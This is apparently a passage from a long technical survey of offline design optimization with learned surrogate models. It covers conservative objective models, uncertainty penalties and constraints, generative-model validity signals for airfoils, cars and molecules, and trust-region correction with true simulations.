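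where $D$ is the dataset, $\mu$ is the distribution of end points and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. Without the last term, the network could reduce the penalty by predicting lower values everywhere. With it, adding a constant to every prediction leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty acts only on the predicted advantage of the end points over the known designs.

The method lowers the predictions for good and bad end points alike. It does not check whether these points are overestimated, because no true values are available there. The final search takes the same number of steps as the searches during training, which keeps it in the region where the penalty was applied.

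Trabucco and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, and under several simplifying assumptions about the network, the predictions at the end points are on average no higher than the true values. If this also holds for the selected design $\hat x$, and the surrogate is accurate at the starting design $x_0$, then

$$f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(x_0) \;\approx\; f(x_0),$$

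and the search does no harm. But the proof covers only the average over end points. A design chosen for its high prediction can still be overestimated, for the reasons behind the optimizer's curse.

### What the penalty does to the surrogate's slopes

A linear surrogate makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the variables are uncorrelated, variable $i$ has variance $v_i$ in the data, and an ordinary fit would give it the slope $s_i$. Gradient ascent moves each design by $k$ times the surrogate's slope, where $k$ is the step size times the number of steps. Holding the end points fixed during each update, as in step 3, training settles where

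$$w_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i + \alpha k}\, s_i.$$

This factor has the same form as the one that shrinks a winning prediction towards the mean, but it shrinks slopes, most strongly for variables that hardly vary in the data. If $\alpha k = 1$, a variable with variance 1 keeps half its slope, and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%.

In the earlier example of manifold drift, the penalty would reduce the random slope in $x_2$ to zero. But if engineers have barely varied some dimension of a wing and the true objective rises steeply along it, the penalty also removes nearly all of that real slope from the surrogate, which hides an opportunity to improve the design.

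COMs rescale every variable to a variance of 1, but combinations of variables can still have small variances. If two rescaled variables have a correlation of 0.98, the variance is 1.98 in the direction where they rise together and 0.02 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The surrogate keeps 66% of its slope in the first direction and 2% in the second. This flattening helps when the unusual combination is a bad design, such as a car without wheels, but it can also make the optimizer miss good designs that nobody has tried.

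A linear surrogate has no peak even with the penalty, so the penalty only slows the search. With a neural network, which can represent curved functions, the penalty can create a peak near the data, and the search stops there.

### Choosing the penalty weight

A COM becomes an ordinary surrogate when $\alpha$ is very small, and the search never leaves the data when $\alpha$ is very large. A suitable value also depends on the units of the objective, so Trabucco and colleagues rescale the true values to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the difference between the average prediction at the end points and on the known designs. The training procedure adjusts $\alpha$ to stay within this limit.

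They set the limit to 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones. On a continuous task, 50 steps of gradient ascent should therefore raise the average prediction by at most half a standard deviation. When they varied the limit on Hopper and on a gene-expression task, higher limits gave more stable searches within the range they tried, which is surprising because a higher limit allows more optimism.

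### Results

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks, five of which are in the final Design-Bench. COMs scored best or within one standard deviation of the best on four tasks, and were the only method to beat the best design in the training data on all seven. Their average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on one ordinary network and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average prediction of five networks.

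Much of that lead comes from Hopper, where COMs scored 2.056. Without Hopper, their average would be 0.81, compared with 0.79 for conditioning by adaptive sampling, a method that uses a generative model to keep designs realistic.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, later ran both COMs and plain gradient ascent on six Design-Bench tasks, again scoring the best of 128 designs:

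| Task | Best visible design | Plain gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.896 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.483 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.946 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.628 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.633 |

COMs did much better on Ant and somewhat better on D'Kitty, the two tasks on which plain gradient ascent did not improve on the data. On the other four, plain gradient ascent scored slightly higher, by margins comparable to the variation between runs. So pessimism prevents a large loss where the surrogate misleads the search and seems to lower the score slightly where it doesn't.

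The median designs in Design-Bench show the same pattern more strongly. COMs had a median of 0.519 on Ant and 0.885 on D'Kitty, compared with 0.134 and 0.509 for plain gradient ascent. On Superconductor, plain gradient ascent scored higher, with a median of 0.476 compared with 0.386 for COMs.

### Other ways to train a cautious surrogate

Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, make predictions less confident where the data say little. To judge a design $x$, the method considers a set of possible values for it. For each value $y$, it trains a model on the dataset plus the invented example $(x, y)$, and records the probability $p_{x,y}(y \mid x)$ that this model then gives to $y$. Dividing by the total gives the final distribution:

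$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{x,y}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_{x,y'}(y' \mid x)}.$$

Close to known designs, a model can fit an invented value only if that value agrees with the data, so the distribution stays narrow. Far from them, a flexible network can fit almost any value. If ten evenly spaced values all receive a probability of 0.9, normalization reduces each to 0.1, and the average prediction falls to the middle of the range. The exact calculation is impractical, so Fu and Levine approximate it. Their approximation still requires several models and discrete levels for the objective, while COMs need only one ordinary network.

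Robust model adaptation, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to keep the surrogate smooth near the current design. According to Kim and colleagues, it blurs the training data slightly, finds the small change to the network's weights that increases the loss most, and trains the network to keep the loss low despite that change. During the search, it readjusts the surrogate around each new design. A smoother surrogate has fewer of the narrow ripples that stop or divert gradient ascent. In Dao and colleagues' comparison, robust model adaptation did worse than COMs on four of the six tasks, slightly better on Superconductor, and equally well on ChEMBL.

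Dao and colleagues penalize a surrogate's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that small random changes to the network's weights will shift its average prediction on the dataset by more than a set amount. Among surrogates that fit the data equally well, training then favours the one whose predictions change least. They added this penalty to 11 existing methods on six tasks, and scores rose in 56 of the 66 cases. The average rise in those 56 cases was 2.1 percentage points on the Design-Bench scale.

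The average gain over all 66 cases was about 1.8 points, and one case gained 30 points, a quarter of the total. Most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The gains for COMs ranged from 0.3 to 3.6 points. The consistency of the results is therefore better evidence for the penalty than the size of any one gain.

COMs have become a standard baseline. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (April 2026) compares against them and against newer methods that train surrogates to rank designs or match slopes. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists conservative training among many remedies for overestimation, all of which depend on whether the surrogate is reliable at the designs the search visits.

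In the 2026 journal version of their survey, Kim and colleagues conclude that the field still needs fundamentally better estimates of surrogate uncertainty, and that it is rarely clear from benchmark scores whether a method succeeded through a better surrogate, a better search or chance. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) discusses COMs but uses a simpler method, which limits how far a wing may be from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data.

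### Can pessimism prevent real improvements?

Pessimistic training reduces overestimation at the selected design but can increase underestimation at the true best design, and these two errors together bound regret. A surrogate that underestimates every new design avoids overestimation, but it can also keep the optimizer from selecting any of them.

The NAS task may be an example. COMs scored 0.459 there, barely above the best visible network, while CMA-ES on an ordinary surrogate scored 0.985. But plain gradient ascent scored only 0.433, so the gap may be due more to gradient search over discrete choices than to pessimism.

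Supporters of COMs can reply that the models' pessimism does not confine the search to the known range of performance. In the 2021 tests, which withheld some designs, COMs beat the best visible design on every task. But those results use the best of 128 designs. On Hopper, the median COMs design scored 0.375, far below the best known controller at 1.0, so an engineer who could test only one design would have much weaker grounds for expecting an improvement.

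### Tuning without true evaluations

The penalty weight, step size and number of steps all affect the result, but an offline designer has no true scores to use in choosing them. Design-Bench (Trabucco et al., 2022) requires every method to choose its settings from the dataset alone.

Researchers have not always been this strict in practice. Dao and colleagues report using the true evaluator to find settings that work across all tasks, and they describe this as following the 2021 work on COMs. In that work, Trabucco and colleagues plot true scores for different limits but say that the algorithm has no access to those scores.

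COMs use the same limit for every task of a given type, so the limit is at least not tuned separately for each task. Dao and colleagues also devised a procedure that selects settings using only the dataset, and it selected the same ones as tuning with the true evaluator had. In *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, Qi, Su and colleagues train the surrogate's internal features to look alike for optimized and known designs. They report that this leads to offline tuning rules that work well in practice.

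Another option is to hold back some of the best known designs and choose the settings under which the surrogate predicts them well. But Kim and colleagues note that the surrogate then trains without some of the most valuable data.

These replies weaken the objection for problems similar to the benchmark tasks. But a setting that works for robot bodies and DNA sequences may still be wrong for a wing, and a fixed dataset can't show this with certainty.

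### Benchmarks scored by learned models

Synthesizing new superconductors for every benchmark run is impractical, so Design-Bench scores the Superconductor and ChEMBL tasks with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The optimizer never searches these models directly, but their errors can still inflate its designs' scores. If the surrogate and the random forest overestimate the same design, the benchmark counts a spurious optimum as a success. Kim and colleagues criticize the Superconductor task for this reason.

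The random forest for superconductors ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The correlation for ChEMBL is 0.71, and Trabucco and colleagues chose that laboratory test because most of the others gave less than 0.5. Both correlations come from held-out designs, so they don't measure accuracy on optimized ones.

Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark less realistic, but consider the tradeoff worthwhile because many real problems require physical experiments. The scoring models have an advantage over the surrogates because they learn from the full dataset, including the better designs that the methods aren't given. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest one. This limits how far its errors can inflate a score, though a worthless material could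 still score close to 1.

The objection affects some results more than others. Three of the seven tasks in the 2021 tests of COMs used learned scoring models. Trabucco and colleagues later dropped two of them, on fluorescent proteins and gene expression, because the methods' scores were too similar to tell apart. The TF Bind tasks have measured scores, but Kim and colleagues consider them too easy because even plain gradient ascent does very well on them. The strongest evidence for COMs therefore comes from the simulated robots, where the scores are exact and plain gradient ascent often fails.

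### A dispute over optimized molecules

Drug designers often search for molecules using a learned model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein. Checking a prediction means making the molecule and testing it, so researchers have looked for ways to detect exploitation of the model's errors without laboratory work. Renz and colleagues (2019) proposed a test that uses control models in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*.

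They split the known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers. They trained the first on one half, the second on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. The optimizer maximized the first classifier's score. If it were finding molecules that are really active, all three scores should rise together. A gap between the first and second scores would indicate that the molecules fit accidents of one training run, and a gap between the first and third could also reflect peculiarities of one half of the data.

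As the optimization continued, the first score rose above both control scores. Renz and colleagues took this as evidence that the optimizers were exploiting features specific to the model they were maximizing.

Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, examined how the same kinds of classifiers scored existing molecules, which no optimizer had produced. Even among these, molecules that scored highly on the first classifier tended to score lower on the control classifiers. Langevin and colleagues therefore attributed the problem to the predictive models instead of the optimizers. When they used classifiers that agreed better on existing molecules, the optimized molecules scored highly on the controls too.

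The optimizer's curse explains why a gap between two models' scores can appear without any unusual molecules. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, and their correlation on existing molecules is 0.7. A molecule that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean on the first model will, on average, score only 2.1 above it on the second. The gap of 0.9 comes from selecting on one model's score, and it would appear even if the molecule came from a catalogue.

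A rising gap is therefore not enough to show that the search has moved into a region where the model is unreliable. The control score has to be compared with a baseline, the average control score of existing molecules with the same score from the optimized model. In the example, a control score of 2.1 would match the baseline, while 1.2 would leave 0.9 of the gap unexplained. This comparison is difficult at very high scores, because few or no existing molecules may have them.

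Langevin and colleagues' explanation matters to a chemist mainly for choosing a remedy, because a molecule whose high score is partly luck is overestimated whether the luck was already in the data or came from the optimizer's search. If the models already disagree on existing molecules, the chemist needs a better predictor or should shrink its scores, and keeping the search close to the data will not remove the disagreement. If the models disagree more on optimized molecules than on existing ones, restricting the search is more likely to help.

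Neither study measured the activity of the optimized molecules in a laboratory. Control models can expose errors that differ between models, but not errors that all the models share. If every known active molecule contains a particular chemical group, all three classifiers may learn to give high scores to molecules that contain it, including inactive ones.

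## Keeping the search where the surrogate can be trusted

Pessimistic training changes the surrogate so that an optimizer is less likely to leave the known designs. Engineers can instead leave the surrogate unchanged and restrict the search, which is useful when several projects share one surrogate or when nobody has the data to retrain it. The restriction depends on a validity signal, a number that estimates how reliable the surrogate's prediction is at a given design.

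### A constraint or a penalty

Let $u(x)$ be the estimated size of the surrogate's error at a design. A hard constraint excludes every design where this uncertainty is above a limit:

$$\max_x\; \hat f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \le u_{\max}.$$

A penalty subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction:

$$\max_x\; \hat f(x) - \lambda\, u(x).$$

Suppose three wings could replace an existing one, and the designer wants the largest saving in drag, measured in counts:

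| Wing | Predicted saving | Uncertainty | Prediction minus uncertainty | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| C | 22 | 15 | 7 | 8 |

An unrestricted search selects wing C. Limiting uncertainty to 4 counts excludes C, and the search selects B, which is truly the best. A limit of 2 counts also excludes B, leaving only A. With a penalty instead of a limit, the search selects C if $\lambda$ is below 0.67, B if it is between 0.67 and 2, and A if it is above 2.

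The penalty and the constraint treat extreme predictions differently. If the surrogate predicted a saving of 40 counts for C, the penalized value at $\lambda=1$ would be 25 and C would win, while the constraint would still exclude it. But the constraint ignores differences in uncertainty below the limit, so a constrained search often ends close to that limit. For example, a wing with a predicted saving of 14.1 counts and an uncertainty of 4 would beat B under the constraint.

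Shrinkage, the correction for the optimizer's curse, also lowers uncertain predictions. If true savings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 counts, and the uncertainties are standard deviations, shrinkage reduces the three predictions to 9.8, 12.3 and 4.9 counts and also selects B. It requires a prior but no choice of $\lambda$.

A short derivation shows what a penalty can guarantee. Suppose the surrogate's error is never larger than $\lambda u(x)$ in either direction, and the search finds the design $\hat x$ with the highest penalized value. Then

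$$f(\hat x) \ge \hat f(\hat x) - \lambda u(\hat x) \ge \hat f(x^*) - \lambda u(x^*) \ge f(x^*) - 2\lambda u(x^*).$$

Regret is therefore at most $2\lambda u(x^*)$, which depends only on the uncertainty at the truly best design. Without the penalty, the same assumption gives a bound of $\lambda u(\hat x) + \lambda u(x^*)$, and $u(\hat x)$ can be very large when the search is unrestricted. In the example, the penalty lowers the bound from 18 counts to 6.

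For a hard constraint, let $x_T$ be the best design inside the permitted region, and suppose that no prediction there is off by more than $\delta$. Regret is then at most

$$2\delta + \big[f(x^*) - f(x_T)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the loss caused by the restriction. Tightening the limit usually reduces $\delta$ but can increase this loss. Both guarantees are useful only if a very good design lies where the surrogate is reliable.

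### How NeuralFoil learns its confidence score

The validity signal that kept the glider's wing within NeuralFoil's reliable range is a classifier. Sharpe and Hansman trained the network to predict lift, drag, and whether XFoil would converge. The 44% of runs that failed to converge are useless for learning drag, but they serve as examples of what to avoid.

A classifier trained only on convergence could give high confidence to a shape unlike anything in the data. Far from its training data, NeuralFoil's network changes almost linearly, and its raw output may happen to be rising. Sharpe and Hansman prevent this by subtracting a squared distance from the raw output $\ell$:

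$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(z) - d^2(z))}}, \qquad d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Here $z$ contains 25 inputs: the 18 shape numbers and seven that describe the flow. The vector $\mu$ is their average over the training data, and $S$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ measures how far $z$ is from $\mu$, giving more weight to directions in which the training data vary little.

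For example, suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Raising both by 1 gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 100. Separate limits on each input would treat the two changes alike.

The squared distance eventually outgrows any linear rise in the raw output, so confidence must fall to zero far enough from the data, though that can be a long way out. If the raw output rises by 10 for every unit of distance, confidence stays above one half until the distance reaches 10.

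The distance term also makes the region of high confidence closer to convex, which helps a gradient-based optimizer that uses the score as a constraint. Sharpe and Hansman gave the term a weight of one and suggested that developers could vary it according to how much extrapolation they will accept.

NeuralFoil's confidence score isn't in units of drag, so a designer can't tell from a confidence of 0.6 how many counts the prediction may be off by. This makes the score easier to use as a limit than as a penalty. NeuralFoil can also be wrong about a case that XFoil solves easily, and the score isn't trained to detect that kind of error.

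Sharpe and Hansman recommend two further restrictions for difficult problems, neither of which involves learning. An airfoil's thickness must be positive everywhere, and its surface must not be too wavy. They measure waviness from the weights $c_i$ that describe each surface:

$$w = \sum_i (c_{i+1} - 2c_i + c_{i-1})^2,$$

summed over both surfaces. Three equal weights in a row add nothing, while weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 add 0.16. As a rule of thumb, they limit $w$ to four times its value for the starting airfoil, because the flow close to a sharply curving surface is inherently hard to predict.

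### Minimizing an upper bound on drag

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, tested an uncertainty penalty on airfoils for airliners. As such an airfoil approaches the speed of sound, shock waves on its upper surface strengthen and drag rises steeply. They described the airfoil's shape with twenty numbers and tried to minimize its average drag at six Mach numbers from 0.71 to 0.76, with lift fixed and limits on cross-sectional area, pitching moment and thickness near the front.

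The surrogate was trained on 17,386 CFD results for 1,420 airfoils. Its inputs are the airfoil's shape and the surface pressure and friction from one CFD run at cruising speed, and it predicts drag at other speeds. Every candidate therefore gets one CFD run, but the result is never used to correct the surrogate.

An ordinary encoder-decoder network compresses its inputs into a short list of numbers, here 18, and computes drag from them. In the probabilistic version, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 18 numbers. The network then draws 16 random lists from these distributions and computes drag from each. The average of the results is the prediction $m$, and their standard deviation $s$ indicates the uncertainty. The network uses each list for all six Mach numbers, so an error common to the six drags doesn't cancel when the program averages them.

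The training loss is the squared prediction error plus a small multiple of a term that keeps the distributions close to standard normal. Random variation between draws can only add to the squared error, so minimizing that error alone pushes $s$ towards zero. When Yang and colleagues left out the second term, the predictions were accurate but the uncertainty estimates were poor.

No part of this loss requires $s$ to match the actual error, so they calibrated it afterwards. The upper bound on drag is

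$$U = m + \kappa\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{16}}\,s,$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution at a chosen confidence level and $\kappa$ is the calibration factor. The fraction $t/\sqrt{16}$ is the usual one for the uncertainty of an average of 16 draws. It would shrink if the network made more draws, so $\kappa$ has to supply the right scale. They set $\kappa$ so that true drag was above the bound in 5% of the training cases, and chose a corresponding lower bound in the same way. On held-out cases, true drag exceeded the upper bound 6.9% of the time.

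The plain search minimized the drag that an ordinary network predicted, and the penalized search minimized $U$. Both used an evolutionary algorithm with 50 generations of 32 airfoils. Yang and colleagues ran each search five times from each of three starting airfoils: the RAE 2822, a standard test case, and two thinner versions of it. They then checked the final populations with CFD. The table gives average drag reductions in counts:

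| Starting airfoil | Search | Selected design, predicted | Selected design, CFD | Average error | Best in final population, CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% thick | Plain | 22.6 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| 8.1% thick | Penalized | 33.2 | 26.9 | 8.1 | 28.9 |
| 10.1% thick | Plain | 19.8 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 10.1% thick | Penalized | 20.9 | 22.7 | 3.3 | 22.8 |
| RAE 2822 | Plain | 92.9 | 65.4 | 27.5 | 69.9 |
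| RAE 2822 | Penalized | 91.6 | 87.5 | 7.2 | 87.7 |

Both networks had an average error of about 1 count on held-out airfoils. The error was 5 to 29 times as large on the designs the plain search selected.

They also ran the search with CFD alone, which reduced drag by 33.5, 23.4 and 91.5 counts from the three starting points. The best airfoils in the penalized search's final populations achieved 93% of this reduction on average. An engineer who checked only the selected design would get 91% of the reduction with the penalty and 59% without it.

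The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the plain and penalized searches used different networks. For the thinnest airfoil, the penalized search reached a better prediction than the plain one, 33.2 counts compared with 22.6. Adding a penalty can't improve the best prediction a network can give, so the difference must come from the networks or from how well each search converged. The RAE 2822 case is stronger evidence for the penalty itself. There the probabilistic network gave much wider intervals to the airfoils the plain search had selected, so the penalty would have discouraged them. Results also varied widely between runs, although the penalized search did better on average in all three cases.

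Yang and colleagues repeated the test on buffet, an unsteady flow that limits how much lift a wing can safely produce at high speed. The average error in the penalized search's final population was 8% to 70% smaller across the six starting airfoils.

Each penalized search took 7.7 hours, compared with 41.6 for the search that used only CFD. The training data took 830 hours to produce, so the method saves time only if engineers reuse the surrogate for at least about 25 searches.

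### Generative models as a measure of realism

A generative model learns which designs are typical of its training data, so it can also supply a validity signal. Vlastelica, López-Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Generative Inverse Design*, multiply the probability $p(x)$ that such a model gives to a design by a factor that falls as the predicted cost $C(x)$ rises:

$$p(x)\,e^{-C(x)/T}.$$

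Taking the logarithm gives $\log p(x) - C(x)/T$. The first term penalizes improbable designs, and $T$ sets the strength of that penalty relative to the cost. They used this objective to shape tools that catch or guide flowing water. A learned simulator both guided the search and scored the final designs, so the results don't show how the tools would perform in the true simulator.

Wu and colleagues use a similar combination but had a solver check the final designs. Their diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from known examples, each of which contains a shape and the flow around it. The noise that the network would remove, $\epsilon_\theta$, indicates the direction back towards typical examples. It serves as the slope of an energy $E_\theta$, which is low where examples are common. The search minimizes this energy plus a multiple of the design objective $J$:

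$$z_{s-1} = z_s - \eta\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_s, s) + \lambda \nabla J(z_s)\big) + \xi.$$

The list $z$ contains both the shape and the flow, $s$ indexes the noise levels from highest to lowest, and $\xi$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The search starts from pure noise and gradually forms a design. Because the model has learned shapes and flows jointly, the energy is high both for an unusual shape and for a flow that doesn't fit its shape.

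In the airfoil task, 12,288 numbers described the shape, and the objective was to minimize drag minus lift. Wu and colleagues ran every final design in the flow solver Lily-Pad. For a single airfoil, their diffusion-model method reached a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.18, compared with 1.43 for the best of four searches that used an ordinary surrogate. But it came third of the five methods on the objective itself, with 0.080 compared with 0.028 for the best. With two airfoils, it again had the highest ratio but came fourth on the objective.

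Seiler and colleagues argue that following the objective and the generative model in the same step forces a compromise. With too much weight on the objective, the shape degenerates, and with too little, it barely improves. Their method alternates between the two:

1. Take several gradient steps on the objective alone, which gives a latent vector $\hat z$ that may have left the set of realistic shapes.
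2. Mix in some random noise $\epsilon$: $z' = (1-r)\,\hat z + r\,\epsilon$. For cars, $r$ is 0.2. The noise blurs small artifacts that the gradient steps have introduced.
3. Remove the noise with a flow-matching model, a network $v$ trained to carry random noise along nearly straight paths to realistic shapes. The program follows $dz/dt = v(z,t,c)$ from $t = 1-r$ to $t = 1$.
4. Return to step 1.

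The input $c$ is the objective value reached in step 1, so the correction favors realistic shapes with that value. Without this input, the correction undid much of the progress. In a test on chairs, the version without $c$ reached the target volume for 70% of the chairs within the allowed time, while the full method reached the target for all of them in fewer than half as many iterations.

For cars, the method produced more realistic shapes than the five it was compared with, including one that penalizes unrealistic shapes. But on a measure where lower scores mean closer resemblance to real cars, it scored 62 after a 10% reduction in predicted drag and 89 after a 30% reduction. Plain gradient descent scored 85 after a 10% reduction, so a more ambitious target can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

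Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning*, use a learned energy to control the size of the search's steps. They multiply each update by

$$R(x) = c\,\frac{E_Q - E(x)}{E_Q - E_P},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $E_P$ is the average energy of good known designs and $E_Q$ is that of risky designs generated by a random search. The steps have full size near the good known designs and shrink to nothing as the energy approaches $E_Q$. Their problems have several conflicting objectives, where overestimating one can make a poor design appear to beat many good ones. Their method had the best average rank in the comparison, both for quality and for variety of designs.

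The strength of the evidence depends on what evaluated the final designs:

| Work | Restriction on the search | Evaluation of final designs |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Upper bound on predicted drag | CFD |
| Vlastelica and colleagues | Diffusion model | Learned simulator only |
| Wu and colleagues | Diffusion model | Flow solver |
| Seiler and colleagues, cars | Flow-matching correction | CFD on 20 cars per method |

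### Errors in the validity signal

A learned validity signal has errors too, and the search can exploit them. If the estimated uncertainty of wing C were 5 counts instead of 15, its penalized value would be 17 and the search would select it again. The optimizer's curse applies to the penalized prediction as well as the raw one, so the search now favours designs whose uncertainty the model underestimates.

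The usual defence, that the surrogate must overestimate a design and the signal must also miss the error, is weaker in a large search. If a surrogate badly overestimates 100 of 10,000 candidates and the signal catches 95% of them, five remain, and one is enough to mislead the search. The two errors may also have a common cause, such as a lack of data in one region. A gradient-based optimizer can also follow the slopes of both outputs at once towards a design where both are wrong.

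One such failure is the ShapeBench airfoil that NeuralFoil overestimated despite the strict limit on confidence. Yang and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimates were less well calibrated for the thinnest airfoil, which lies outside the training data, where the estimates matter most. Even with the penalty, the final populations in that case included airfoils whose true drag was above the supposed upper bound. The penalized search still found much better airfoils than the plain one.

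Signals that engineers calculate directly, such as the Mahalanobis distance and the limit on waviness, avoid this problem because they have no learned errors for an optimizer to exploit. However, they measure only how unusual a shape is. Yang and colleagues suggest checking how closely a predicted flow satisfies the equations of fluid motion, which would test the prediction itself.

### Realistic shapes with wrong predictions

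A car can look normal and still have more drag than the surrogate predicts. Seiler and colleagues optimized 20 cars with each method until the surrogate predicted a 30% reduction in drag, then simulated them with the CFD program OpenFOAM. With the flow correction, the simulated reduction was 17%.

They attribute the gap to the surrogate being an imperfect approximation and to it predicting only pressure drag, while the simulation also includes friction. Because the two drag values measure different things, the whole gap can't be counted as a failure on unfamiliar shapes.

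The correction reduced the surrogate's average error in the drag coefficient only slightly, from 0.048 with plain gradient descent to 0.041. Most of the error remained after the cars had become more realistic. The correction cannot detect this error because its target drag value is the surrogate's own prediction.

Realism and accuracy therefore need separate checks. A generative model can keep a car design from losing its wheels, while an uncertainty estimate can indicate that the surrogate's drag prediction is doubtful. Seiler and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the surrogate's uncertainty to adjust the balance between gradient steps and correction.

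### When the best designs lie outside the trusted region

All these methods assume that a good design exists where the surrogate is reliable. Yang and colleagues' results support this assumption for airfoils within a well-sampled family. The penalized search achieved 96% to 97% of the CFD search's improvement for the two thicker airfoils, and 86% for the one outside the training data. The CFD search may itself have missed better airfoils, so their conclusion that the penalty does not hinder the search for the optimum is a little too strong.

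One of their buffet cases also shows a possible drawback of the penalty. The airfoil they picked from the plain search could produce 29% more lift than the starting airfoil before buffet began, while the one from the penalized search could produce 20% more. CFD confirmed both figures. However, the penalized airfoil had a much better lift-to-drag ratio at cruise, so neither airfoil was better on both measures.

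An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows more clearly that a search can stay where predictions are accurate and still return a worse design. The task was to choose the starting positions and speeds of two bouncing balls so that they would finish near the centre of a box. Over 24 time steps, the length used in training, the diffusion method gave both the most accurate predictions and the best results. Over 54 steps, its predictions were as accurate as those of the best gradient search, but the balls finished an average of 0.165 from the centre, compared with 0.129 for the gradient search.

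The trusted region also depends on which designs are in the training data. Vlastelica and colleagues trained their generative model on tools from earlier optimization runs, and it did much worse when those tools had been made for a different task. Removing poor designs from the data helped, but the best results came from data that still included some. The researchers suggest that a small set of excellent designs covers too little of the design space.

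In the car experiment, three of the less restricted methods achieved true drag reductions of 19% to 21%, compared with 17% for the flow correction. Seiler and colleagues say these methods did so by destroying the car, either turning it into a blob or removing its wheels. The lower drag is real, so this is another case of a missing requirement.

A generative model can thus stand in for unwritten requirements, but it also favors design habits that are merely common in its training data. If every car in that data has exposed wheels, the correction may remove a practical wheel cover that reduces drag. Writing the real requirement into the problem, such as room for four wheels of a given size, would allow the cover and still exclude the blob.

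Wu and colleagues' method lets a search go beyond the training data while still relying on it. They train a model on flow around single shapes, then apply it to each of two airfoils in a shared flow and average the corrections. Each airfoil has to be realistic, but the arrangement can be new. The search placed one airfoil behind the other, in a formation with 54% less drag than the two flying separately. The method works when the parts of a design follow rules the model has learned, even if the whole design is unlike anything in the training data.

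If the improvement lies in the parts themselves, a wider limit or a smaller penalty will let the search reach it, but will also admit the designs that the restriction was meant to exclude. The fixed surrogate's predictions can't separate the improvement from those designs, but trust-region methods that run new simulations can, because they test designs near the edge of the region before letting the search go further.

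## Correcting the surrogate with true evaluations during the search

When an engineer simulates a spurious optimum during the search, the result is worse than the surrogate predicted. Retraining the surrogate on that result lowers its prediction for that design, and the search moves elsewhere.

In the earlier one-variable example, the true objective is $-x^2$, the surrogate is $-x^2+0.1x^3$, and a population search ends at $x=15$, where the predicted value is 112.5 and the true value is −225. Suppose the engineer refits the coefficient of $x^3$ to this true value and to 1,000 designs between −1 and 1. The 1,000 designs alone would give a coefficient of 0.1. Adding the single simulation at $x=15$ removes the spurious optimum by lowering the coefficient to about 0.000001, because a larger one would miss the new result by a wide margin.

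A neural network may change much less. It can fit a dip at $x=15$ and still predict a high value at $x=14$, so the next search may return a design close to the one that just failed. A single result among hundreds also adds little to the training loss. Engineers therefore often simulate several designs around a failed optimum or give the new results extra weight.

True evaluations also let the search return the best design it has simulated, as Forrester and Keane recommend. That design's value then comes from a simulation rather than a surrogate prediction, though a better design may still exist.

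### One trust-region iteration

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, confine each search of the surrogate to a neighbourhood of the current design, called the trust region, and resize it after every simulation. One iteration has six steps:

1. Take a design $x_k$ that has a simulated value, and adjust the surrogate so that its value and slope at $x_k$ equal the simulator's. Call the adjusted surrogate $a_k$.
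2. Search $a_k$ for the best design within a distance $\Delta_k$ of $x_k$. The move to that design is the step $s$.
3. Simulate the new design.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one:

$$r = \frac{f(x_k+s)-f(x_k)}{a_k(x_k+s)-f(x_k)}.$$

5. Move to the new design if its simulated value is better, and otherwise stay at $x_k$.
6. Enlarge the radius if $r$ is above an upper threshold, typically 0.75. Cut it to a fraction of the step length if $r$ is below a lower threshold, typically 0.10. In between, set it equal to the step length.

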